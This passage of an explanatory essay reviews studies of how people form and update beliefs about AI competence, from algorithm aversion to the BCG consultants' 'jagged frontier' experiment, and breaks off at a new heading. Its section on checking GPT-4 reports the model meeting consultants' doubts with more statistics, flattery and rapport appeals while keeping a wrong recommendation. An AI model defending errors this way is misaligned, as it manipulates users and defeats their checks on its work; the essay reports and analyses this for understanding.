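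Projection can also leave a user worse off when the AI improves, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and calculus. In the model of He and colleagues, a user loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one that suits her best. Suppose that a safe default choice gives her an average loss of 1, that looking into the case herself would take too much effort, and that the AI's choices are off by 2.1, a loss of about 4.4. If she notices only half of that gap, she expects a loss of about 1.1 and keeps the default. If the AI improves so that its choices are off by only 1.9, she expects to lose about 0.9, hands over the decision, and loses about 3.6. A user with correct beliefs would have kept the default in both cases.

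### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto an AI that seems less human. They presented the same AI in two ways. One group saw it as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and example answers typed out as if live. The other group saw it as a "black box", described without any reference to people.

Participants saw 60 problems, half easy and half hard, and gave each one to either a person or the AI. After each choice they learned whether the solver they had picked had succeeded. At the end they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. Of the 59 participants who had worked with Morgan, 34% chose the AI for both kinds, compared with 15% of the 58 who had worked with the black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

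More than half of the Morgan group therefore chose a split that a manager who projected fully would never keep. The theorem describes the extreme case of full projection, and most participants didn't project that much. They also learned during the task. In an earlier sample, participants who thought Morgan was good at one kind of problem tended at first to think it was good at the other. By the end, this link was a little over half as strong as it had been at the start.

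The evidence that the black box leads to better decisions is weaker than the 73% suggests. In the earlier, larger sample (150 and 159 participants), people with the black box also chose full adoption less often, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people found harder. The black box group made the best choice more often only in the second sample, after they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

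Some people would also have chosen full adoption just because of the small sample they saw. On the easy problems, the average participant in the Morgan group saw about 14 results from the AI and 16 from people. If someone picked the solver with the better record, they would pick the AI by chance about a quarter of the time, even though people were 12 points better. The 34% in the Morgan group isn't far above that. The difference between the two groups is better evidence for an effect of presentation than either percentage on its own.

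The black box also lowered people's opinion of the AI from the start:

| Believed AI success rate | Morgan | Black box | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, before the 60 choices | 89% | 75% | 66% |
| Hard problems, before | 79% | 63% | 66% |
| Easy problems, after | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| Hard problems, after | 70% | 65% | 66% |

A presentation that included a name and a logo raised participants' expectations by about 15 points before they had made any choices. This fits earlier research, cited in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), which found that human-like cues can lead people to overestimate AI's competence.

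After the 60 choices, the Morgan group rated the AI about 5 points too high on easy problems, and the black box group about 5 points too low. The black box group was no more accurate, but underrating the AI favoured the right decision, which was to give those problems to people. If the AI had been slightly better than people at the easy problems, the same caution would have produced more wrong decisions. When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' starting beliefs, the difference in full adoption hardly changed, so lower expectations at the start don't fully explain it.

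### Equally useless answers to parents

Dewey, the chatbot in the field experiment, runs on the parenting website ParentData.org. It matches each question to a stock of staff-checked answers and doesn't write new ones, so when it fails, it usually gives sound advice about something else.

Dreyfuss and Raux looked for pairs of real conversations in which two parents asked the same question and both got a useless answer. In one pair, the parents asked which car seat to buy. One got advice on where in the car to install it, and the other on choosing a brand of baby food. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way. The researchers kept five pairs with similar ratings for usefulness but different ratings for reasonableness.

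They then showed 905 current or prospective parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Everyone saw the same good answers, but 451 participants saw the more reasonable useless answer from each pair and 454 saw the less reasonable one. At the end, each participant could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and about 6 in the second (1.3%) used it.

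In *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), the choice of link was a main outcome registered before the experiment began. Later use was a secondary outcome, and there were about 21 users in all, too few to learn much about the size of the effect.

In at least four of the five pairs, the more reasonable answer was also rated slightly more useful on average. For a question about eating chicken salad while pregnant, the averages were 2.69 and 2.12 out of 5. Differences like this weren't statistically significant, but each answer had only about 26 ratings. The effect on the choice of link remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness, so usefulness probably explains only part of the effect.

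It is harder to say who misjudged the chatbot. Participants whose first useless answer from Dewey was strange put its success rate about 14 points lower than the others did. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their average estimates can't both have been right. Dreyfuss and Raux think the strange mistakes made people too pessimistic, since parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, but they didn't test whether strange mistakes predict further failures. Strange mistakes are also easier for users to spot, so someone shopping for a car seat is unlikely to act on advice about baby food but might follow wrong advice that seems more reasonable.

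### Diagrams, and no clear penalty for easy mistakes

If people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans, mistakes on easy tasks should put them off more than mistakes on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and found that whether the mistakes were on easy or hard tasks had no clear effect on how much people would pay to use an AI tool.

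Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams made of connected boxes, from chains of three boxes to branching diagrams with seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. For some participants it failed on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, and at the end saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

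Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A success paid $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This makes it sensible to bid exactly what using the tool is worth. A participant who thinks she has a 60% chance of success and doesn't mind risk should bid $0.30.

Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They were $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones. Adjusting for other factors reduced that difference to about one cent, with a margin of error of roughly two cents.

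The reaction to the number of errors was quite small as well. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%, which would have lowered bids by 20 cents if people had taken those rates at face value. Bids fell by only 6 cents, equivalent to a drop of 12 points in the expected success rate. By the updating rule in the first section, that is how someone would react if her prior belief were worth about 23 observations. Participants had good reason for some caution, because they had watched the tool follow someone else's instructions and would now have to write their own. But the result gives no support to the idea that people overreact to a few failures. (Studies of algorithm aversion, which the next section covers, have often found stronger reactions.)

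### Could both sets of results be right?

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well the pattern of an AI's successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is about what the AI can and can't do. Alignment helps her reach clarity from fewer examples, but she can reach it without alignment if the pattern is easy to see or she has enough experience. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but nobody is put off by this because everyone knows what calculators are for.

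In the diagram experiment, the pattern "fails on small diagrams" was strange but about as easy to spot as "fails on large diagrams". Dewey's mistakes had no pattern that a parent could have learned from two examples. A strange mistake that fits no pattern might make a user wonder what else could go wrong.

This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the diagram experiment didn't vary clarity. Anthis and colleagues propose to test it by making errors random or by linking them to features that users are unlikely to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce use more than a strange but obvious one.

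A simpler explanation also follows from Dreyfuss and Raux's own model. Everyone in the diagram experiment saw the tool attempt diagrams of the same ten levels of complexity. Participants who saw it fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones, and in the model a hard success is especially good evidence of ability. In the table near the start of this section, a failure on an easy problem counts 4 to 1 against the solver and a success on a hard problem counts 4 to 1 in its favour, so the two cancel out. A failure on a hard problem and a success on an easy one also cancel out, at 1.5 to 1 each. In the simplest logistic model, the estimate of ability from any fixed set of tasks depends only on how many the solver gets right, not on which ones.

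So even someone who assumed that AI finds the same things hard as people do could have placed the same bids in both conditions. The other experiments didn't have this balance. In the maths experiment on beliefs, participants saw a single result. In the parenting experiment, both groups saw the same three good answers, so nothing offset the stranger mistakes. The diagram experiment is closer to the situation of people who use an AI regularly, since they will see it succeed at hard tasks as well as fail at easy ones. The parenting experiment is closer to the situation of someone who hears only about an absurd mistake.

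In the maths experiment, ChatGPT lost only about 5 points more for failing an easy problem than for failing a hard one. In a bid for a $0.50 reward, 5 points equal 2.5 cents, which is within the margin of error of the diagram experiment. Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Their easy and hard tasks were probably also closer in difficulty, since most adults could draw a chain of three boxes or a branching diagram of seven. In the maths experiment, the share of people who failed was about 68 percentage points higher for the hard problems that participants saw ChatGPT fail than for the easy ones.

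People's stated views of AI may change more easily than how much they will pay for it. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on easy diagrams did hurt these expectations slightly more than errors on hard ones, but the evidence is weak because the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The parenting experiment found an effect on both beliefs and choices, but participants were choosing a free link, so it did not test what they would pay.

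Familiarity with AI might also affect these judgements. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that AI can fail at simple things. Anthis and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs repeating. It also seems at odds with the results of He and colleagues, whose more experienced participants projected about as much as the others. Both results could hold if people learn to expect odd mistakes from AI without getting better at predicting which ones it will make.

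## Carrying an impression from one task to the next

Someone who uses one chatbot to correct emails, plan trips and identify plants has to judge it on each kind of task, and its success rate may differ between them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how quickly people's beliefs about an AI change within one kind of task and how much those beliefs carry over to the next.

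### One assistant, three success rates

The 240 participants, all American adults, worked with the same simulated assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

In each trial, the participant either answered a question herself or let the AI answer it. She then saw the AI's answer and the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

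To work out how far she should have moved, the researchers needed to know how firmly she held her prior belief. Before each task they asked what she would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. Suppose she starts at 80% and expects to rise to about 82% after a right answer and fall to about 73% after a wrong one. By the Beta updating rule from the first section, her prior is worth ten observations. The Bayesian change in belief after answer number t is then

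(outcome − belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the weight of the prior, and the belief is the one a Bayesian would hold just before the answer. If the first answer is wrong, this gives (0 − 0.80) / 11, a fall of about 7 points to 73%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave her at about 76%.

The gap grows over a whole task. If she starts the grammar task at 80% and sees the AI get three answers out of ten right, a Bayesian with her prior would end at 55%. If she updates at half the Bayesian rate, she ends at about 68%. The AI is right 30% of the time, so her estimate is about 38 points too high. Her slow updating accounts for about 13 of those points. The other 25 come from starting with a high expectation and holding it firmly, which Bayes' rule allows.

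The benchmark comes from participants' own answers to hypothetical questions, so the result means that people changed their beliefs less than those answers implied. Some people can't answer such questions sensibly, and the strictest checks left only 3,430 updates to analyse. People made 0.52 of the Bayesian change under those checks and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser ones. Noise in the answers would tend to make updates look smaller than they were, so the finding that people underreacted is more certain than the estimate that they made about half the Bayesian change.

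Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When a participant's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, her prior for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Two people who finished the first task with beliefs of 40% and 80% would start the second about 12 to 17 points apart.

Some of this could be general optimism about AI, since people who were more inclined to trust automation started every task with higher expectations. But the order of the tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted what participants expected at the start of the next. Accuracy no longer predicted those expectations once the analysis included the participant's own belief, as one would expect if experience affects later expectations through the impression it leaves.

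The effect on use was modest. Biswas and colleagues found that a 10-point higher belief in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about a fifth, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. A carried-over difference of 3 or 4 points would raise the odds by only 6% to 8%.

### Algorithm aversion after twelve misses out of fifteen

These participants reacted too little to each answer, whereas the best-known research on trust in algorithms seems to show people reacting too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments and concludes that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

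In the first experiment, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. One group made 15 predictions of their own, one saw a statistical model's 15 predictions, one did both, and one did neither. The first three groups saw the true result after each prediction. Everyone then chose to be paid for either their own next ten predictions or the model's, earning $1 for each one within five percentiles of the true result.

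People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. The pattern recurred when people chose between the model and another participant. It also recurred when they ranked American states by airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better overall. (In one of the airline experiments, the effect was no longer statistically significant among those people alone.)

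Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles:

| What participants had seen | Expected hit rate of the model | Expected hit rate of their own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own predictions only | 48% | 27% |
| The model's predictions only | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual hit rate, from average bonuses | 18% | 14% |

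Seeing the model's predictions lowered participants' estimate of its hit rate from 47% to 28%, which was still 10 points too high. The model missed about 12 times out of 15 by the standard that determined their pay, so they weren't reacting to just one or two errors. The updating rule predicts a fall to 28% for someone whose prior was worth about nine observations. The airline experiments had a similar result. In the larger one, people expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly before they saw any predictions, and about 15 after they saw ten. The true figure was 6.

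People learned more from the model's misses than from their own, which supports Dietvorst and colleagues' claim that people lose confidence faster in a model. Those who saw only their own predictions lowered their expected hit rate from 37% to 27%, which implies a prior equivalent to about 20 observations. But on average both groups were still too optimistic, as Biswas and colleagues' participants would be after a run of failures.

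A belief can therefore change too little and still lead to a worse choice. Participants had to pick one forecaster for all ten predictions, so their choice depended on which one they thought was better. Those who saw only the model's predictions came to expect a lower hit rate from the model than from themselves. They overestimated their own hit rate by 19 points and the model's by 10. If they had overestimated both by 10 points, they would still have expected the model to do better.

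Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain these choices, though. People who had seen both the model and the human perform still expected the model to do slightly better. Yet in these experiments, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human, as did most of those who were equally confident in both. One possible reason is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would make the model's errors look more permanent.

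The wrong choice cost an average of 40 cents out of a possible $10 in the first experiment and about 20 cents out of $1 in the airline experiments.

### Algorithm appreciation before any errors

People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). The advice was an average of earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming from other people or from an algorithm. Participants moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. People showed the same preference when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. When 119 academic researchers tried to predict the attraction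 result, on average they expected the opposite.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from the aversion experiments, without showing anyone past results. Given a choice between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. These results are consistent with the earlier experiments, where people who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent.

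Even people who appreciate algorithms can use them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. A single guess adds almost nothing to an average of that many estimates, so participants should have adopted the advice almost completely, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it.

The pattern depends partly on whether people have seen individual results. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes research in which people's preference for algorithmic advice declined when they saw a series of past results instead of an average. A list of ten results with two failures gives much the same information as a stated success rate of 80%, but it shows each failure.

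Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or a stranger's, because people overrate themselves more than they overrate strangers. Professional experience can strengthen this tendency. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals, who largely ignored advice from any source. With advice from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

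The kind of error also matters. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing "blatant" mistakes, which even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise. The parenting chatbot's strange answers in the previous section resemble these mistakes. But according to *Knowing About Knowing*, a later study by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people could overcome their aversion to algorithms if they could modify the algorithm's advice.

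Unlike people in the aversion experiments, Biswas and colleagues' participants decided on each question whether to use the AI, so a bad answer didn't force them to accept or reject it for good. They also reported a belief after every answer, and a belief can shift by a few points, while a choice can only stay the same or flip. If someone's estimate of the AI's success rate falls from 52% to 48%, her belief has barely changed, but she should stop using the AI if her own success rate is 50%.

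### When it makes sense to carry a belief over

Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. Bayes' rule requires a full reset only if the person believes that success on one task is unrelated to success on another. If systems that are good at travel planning also tend to be good at grammar, she should carry over some of her belief from one task to the other.

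In the simplest case, success rates vary equally widely on both tasks and have a correlation of ρ across systems. Someone who raises their estimate for the first task by 10 points should then raise their estimate for the second by 10ρ points. The observed shift of 3 to 4 points would be right if the correlation were 0.3 to 0.4. Carrying the belief over did not help in the experiment, because the researchers had fixed the three success rates in advance. But participants could not have known that, and they may have applied a rule that makes sense in other settings.

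People can still overestimate the correlation. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people they were compared with.

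Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback changed their estimates mainly over the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, their estimates still hadn't reached the true scores.

Kelly and colleagues then used item response theory, a family of models used to score standardised tests, to estimate how closely participants thought abilities on the four topics were related. Participants noticed differences between topics, but even after feedback they expected the AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. The true correlations were similar for AI and people. Participants who saw a weak AI's first results lowered their expectations for all four topics, including maths and video games, where on average they had already been underestimating it.

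Participants were therefore justified in carrying over some of their impression, but they carried over too much. The experiment can't show how closely abilities are related in current chatbots, because the researchers selected the AI systems to resemble particular people.

The right amount of updating is even harder to define when people don't know how reliable an AI is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces. Participants gave the chance that each person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the one that produces the recommendations.) The researchers point out that, without further assumptions about how participants think the AI works, there is no single Bayesian answer to compare theirs with.

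On average, participants moved 7 points towards the recommendation. If an answer counts as correct when it is on the right side of 50%, their accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, while the AI's was 76%. The researchers told about half of them the AI's accuracy, but this made little difference to how they updated.

The average combines two opposite patterns. The AI recommended "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. Someone who took these rates at face value, and treated the recommendation as independent of her own view, should raise a 45% estimate that a person is over 21 to about 69% after an "over 21" recommendation. Participants who started between 40% and 50% rose by only about 8 points. Those who had been nearly sure that the person was under 21 moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%, although the same calculation gives about 7%. The same people appear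 to have reacted too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. The second pattern may arise partly because people who enter 0% on a slider aren't really that certain.

Advice that looked wrong to participants had little effect on whether they followed the AI's next recommendation. There was some sign that they followed it less after the AI had contradicted a view they held strongly and they had barely changed their minds, but the difference was close to zero once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

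### One bad apple

Impressions can also spread from one AI system to another. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) tested this in *One Bad Apple*, a survey experiment with several prediction tasks, each with its own algorithm. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that this happens through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's sense of what people and AI can achieve together. Their experiment is better evidence that spillover occurs than of how large it is.

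*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) compared AI failures with human ones in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. The studies described failures in government services, such as wrong decisions about welfare benefits. People generalised an AI's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised a person's failure to other people. The researchers think this is because people see AI systems as much alike.

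A similar difference appears in moral judgements, though it depends on how broad the group is. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about a chatbot or human assistant that deliberately installed harmful software at work. In the first study, with 720 participants, the story damaged opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants about equally. In the second, with 684, the assistant had a name and every participant rated both AIs in general and humans in general. The AI's action lowered opinions of AIs in general, but the human's action didn't affect opinions of humans in general.

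This difference can be reasonable. Most people have met thousands of other people, so one bad human assistant is almost no evidence about humans in general. They know far fewer AI systems, so one failure should change their expectations of AI more. AI products can also share an underlying model, in which case a failure in one is evidence about another. The inference is much weaker when the systems have nothing in common, as with the unrelated algorithms in Richardson and colleagues' experiment. A manager who rejects a new coding assistant because an older customer-service chatbot gave bad answers may be wrongly generalizing between unrelated systems.

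## Consultants given a task the AI got wrong

Most participants described so far judged AI on short questions unrelated to their jobs. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) doing tasks much like their daily work. The AI was GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. It made the consultants faster and better at developing a new product, but less likely to solve a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

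The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's non-managerial consultants. About half did the product tasks and the rest did the case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4 in a chat tool, or with the same tool plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well. Good work could affect a consultant's bonus, and supervisors learned who had come in the top 20%.

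### Eighteen tasks that GPT-4 did well

The 385 consultants in the first half had to develop a shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, and writing a press release.

Consultants without AI finished 82% of the tasks, those with GPT-4 alone finished 91%, and those who also had the overview finished 93%. On average, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

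The best-known result, that the consultants' work was "more than 40%" better, comes from the 2023 working paper version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The version that *Organization Science* published in March 2026 used three graders per answer instead of two and reported a 32% gain, with average quality rising from 4.4 to about 5.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The gain also depends on who grades the work. Footwear design specialists put it at 36% to 39% across all 18 tasks, but similar specialists who rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas found a gain of 12% to 14%.

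Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that those in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. Some of that gap would probably have appeared even if AI had helped everyone equally. The baseline task lasted only half an hour, so the lower half will include some good consultants who happened to do badly on it.

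### The Kleding case

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. He wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words that recommended a brand, gave reasons and suggested what to do with that brand. BCG uses cases like this in its job interviews.

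The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to read it. Someone who considered both would recommend a different brand from the one GPT-4 suggested when given all the materials. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. A consultant therefore could not find the mistake by checking its numbers against the spreadsheet and had to read the interviews closely.

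| | No AI | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Persuasiveness and coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two AI groups were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI. (The published abstract says "19% less likely", but relative to 84.5% the fall is about 23%.)

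Most consultants with AI, 159 out of 244, still got the case right. At the success rate of the group without AI, about 206 of them would have. So roughly one consultant in five got the case wrong because they relied too much on GPT-4.

Time pressure doesn't explain it. Consultants with the overview used less than half of their hour. A senior BCG manager told the researchers that the firm doesn't consider time spent when it evaluates performance, as long as the work meets the deadline.

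AI also made wrong memos more convincing. The graders who scored persuasiveness didn't know which brand was correct. Wrong memos written without AI averaged 5.3, and the researchers estimated that AI added 1.4 to 1.8 points. Wrong memos written with AI would then average around 7, above the 6.0 average for correct memos written without it. The estimate is rough, since only 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong. If it is about right, a manager who judged the memos by their persuasiveness would often have preferred a wrong one.

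### Advice on prompting

The overview raised average quality on the 18 product tasks from 5.7 to 5.9. On the Kleding case, the group with the overview did 10.6 percentage points worse than the group with GPT-4 alone. This difference is much less certain than the overall harm from using AI on the case. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 point in the overview's favour to 22 points against it.

One possible reason is that the overview made consultants more willing to use GPT-4's text unchanged. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much of that text consultants kept in their answers to the product tasks. They counted the character edits needed to turn GPT-4's closest response into the submitted answer, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means an exact copy. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a consultant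 could get by changing a few words. Scores were higher in the group with the overview.

On those tasks, answers that kept more of GPT-4's text got better grades. Copying would have hurt consultants' results on the Kleding case. But consultants who kept much of the text may have prompted GPT-4 repeatedly until its answer was good, and the researchers couldn't distinguish this from blind trust.

### Where "jagged frontier" comes from

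Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for what the first section called the uneven frontier. The idea wasn't in the research plan they registered before the experiment.

In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that he had come up with the term "jagged intelligence". He used it for models that could solve complex maths problems but failed at some very simple ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied with a link to the working paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term.

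The two terms differ slightly in meaning. Karpathy was describing what a model can do on its own, whereas in the consulting study a task is outside the frontier if people do it worse with AI than without, which depends on the people as well as the model. If every consultant had spotted GPT-4's mistake, the Kleding case wouldn't have been outside the frontier in this sense.

Karpathy later suggested that a model's abilities "spike" in and around fields where answers can be verified automatically, because developers can train the model by rewarding those answers. The published version quotes this explanation. If he is right, the shape of the frontier depends more on which answers are easy to check than on what people find hard.

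### How common are such tasks?

The experiment shows that skilled, motivated people will sometimes follow a plausible wrong answer from AI in their own field. It doesn't measure how often they will encounter one, because the researchers revised the case several times to make sure that GPT-4 would fail it. People still often cite the experiment as evidence that AI makes professionals worse at complex work.

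That frequency determines whether using AI for everything is worthwhile. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 10 points on ordinary tasks (an invented number) and lowers it by 19 points on tasks like the Kleding case. A consultant who can't tell the two apart still succeeds more often with AI as long as fewer than about 34% of her tasks are like Kleding. If one wrong recommendation to a client does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, she has to weigh the two kinds of task differently instead of relying on her average success rate.

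The experiment also gives only weak evidence that the two kinds of task seem equally hard to people. The researchers designed them to be similarly complex, but the product tasks have no correct answers, so there is no accuracy rate to compare with the 84.5% on the case.

The experiment can't test another common reading, that GPT-4's successes lulled the consultants into trusting it. The consultants who did the Kleding case hadn't done the 18 product tasks, and their baseline task involved no AI. The reading would fit the evidence in the previous section that impressions carry over between tasks, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI's strength on neighbouring tasks contributes to such losses. But the consultants may have trusted GPT-4 because of earlier use, its reputation or the quality of its writing, or they may have wanted to save effort. Researchers could test the reading by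 having a random half of the consultants do the product tasks with AI before everyone does the case.

### How the consultants used and checked GPT-4

Members of the same team later analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and the 244 consultants who had worked on the Kleding case with it. They found three ways of working (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*).

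About 27% of the consultants with AI were "self-automators", who delegated the whole case to GPT-4 and changed little or nothing in its answer. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of this group, or about 12% of all the consultants with AI, made no changes at all. Another 60% were "cyborgs", who used GPT-4 at every stage but questioned its answers and asked for revisions. The other 14% were "centaurs", who did the main analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for particular tasks. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel.

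The centaurs were the most accurate, and Candelon and colleagues recommend the centaur approach when accuracy matters most. But the consultants chose how to work, and those who were better at such cases may have been more inclined to do the analysis themselves. Only about 34 consultants were centaurs. A method that keeps the AI out of the main analysis is also bound to look good on a case that the AI gets wrong. On a case that GPT-4 solved and most people didn't, the self-automators might have been the most accurate.

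The cyborgs' results are more worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because many cyborgs did try to check GPT-4's work. Some asked it to validate its own answers, then accepted a confident justification of a wrong one.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a closer analysis of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answer. When they questioned it, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If they pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Still more questions brought a wider mix of arguments and appeals to credibility and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

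When a user asks a chatbot whether it is sure, its later answers are not independent trials, because they come from the same model with its first answer already in the conversation. The user may still feel that she has seen several answers agree. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which in the Kleding case would have meant going back to the interviews.

The analysis doesn't establish how much harm the replies did. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants abandoned a correct view because of them. Users would also want GPT-4 to stand by a correct answer, so one would need to know whether it was equally persistent when it was right and when it was wrong.

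Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, similarly objects that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor's judgment, and he doubts that the case has a correct answer. His doubt has some merit, since the people who designed the case also decided what counted as correct. But about 85% of the consultants without AI reached the same recommendation from the same materials. Even if the case has no correct answer, GPT-4 led a substantial number of consultants away from the conclusion that most of their colleagues reached on their own.

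### Later models and other workplaces

Downes also points out that the model was the GPT-4 of 2023. The case was built around that model's weaknesses, and a current model may well find the clue in the interviews. If it did, consultants with AI might now do better on the Kleding case than those without. According to the published version, likewise, any given task "may move inside with the release of a new model". The 60.0% and 70.6% therefore don't show how consultants would do with today's AI. A later section describes how the research group Epoch AI tested much newer models on its own staff's work.

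Studies of other jobs suggest that AI's effect depends on the user as well as the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare their results with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found that AI made less skilled customer support workers more productive but did little for the most skilled. Choi and Schwarcz (2024) found that AI helped the weakest students a great deal on law school exams but made the strongest do worse.

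Otis and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern among small business owners in Kenya. AI advice had no average effect because it helped the stronger entrepreneurs, while the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. These entrepreneurs were using AI in their own businesses, unlike the consultants, so the study is better evidence that AI advice can do harm when nobody has designed the task to make the AI fail.

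## Wrong answers that users count as right

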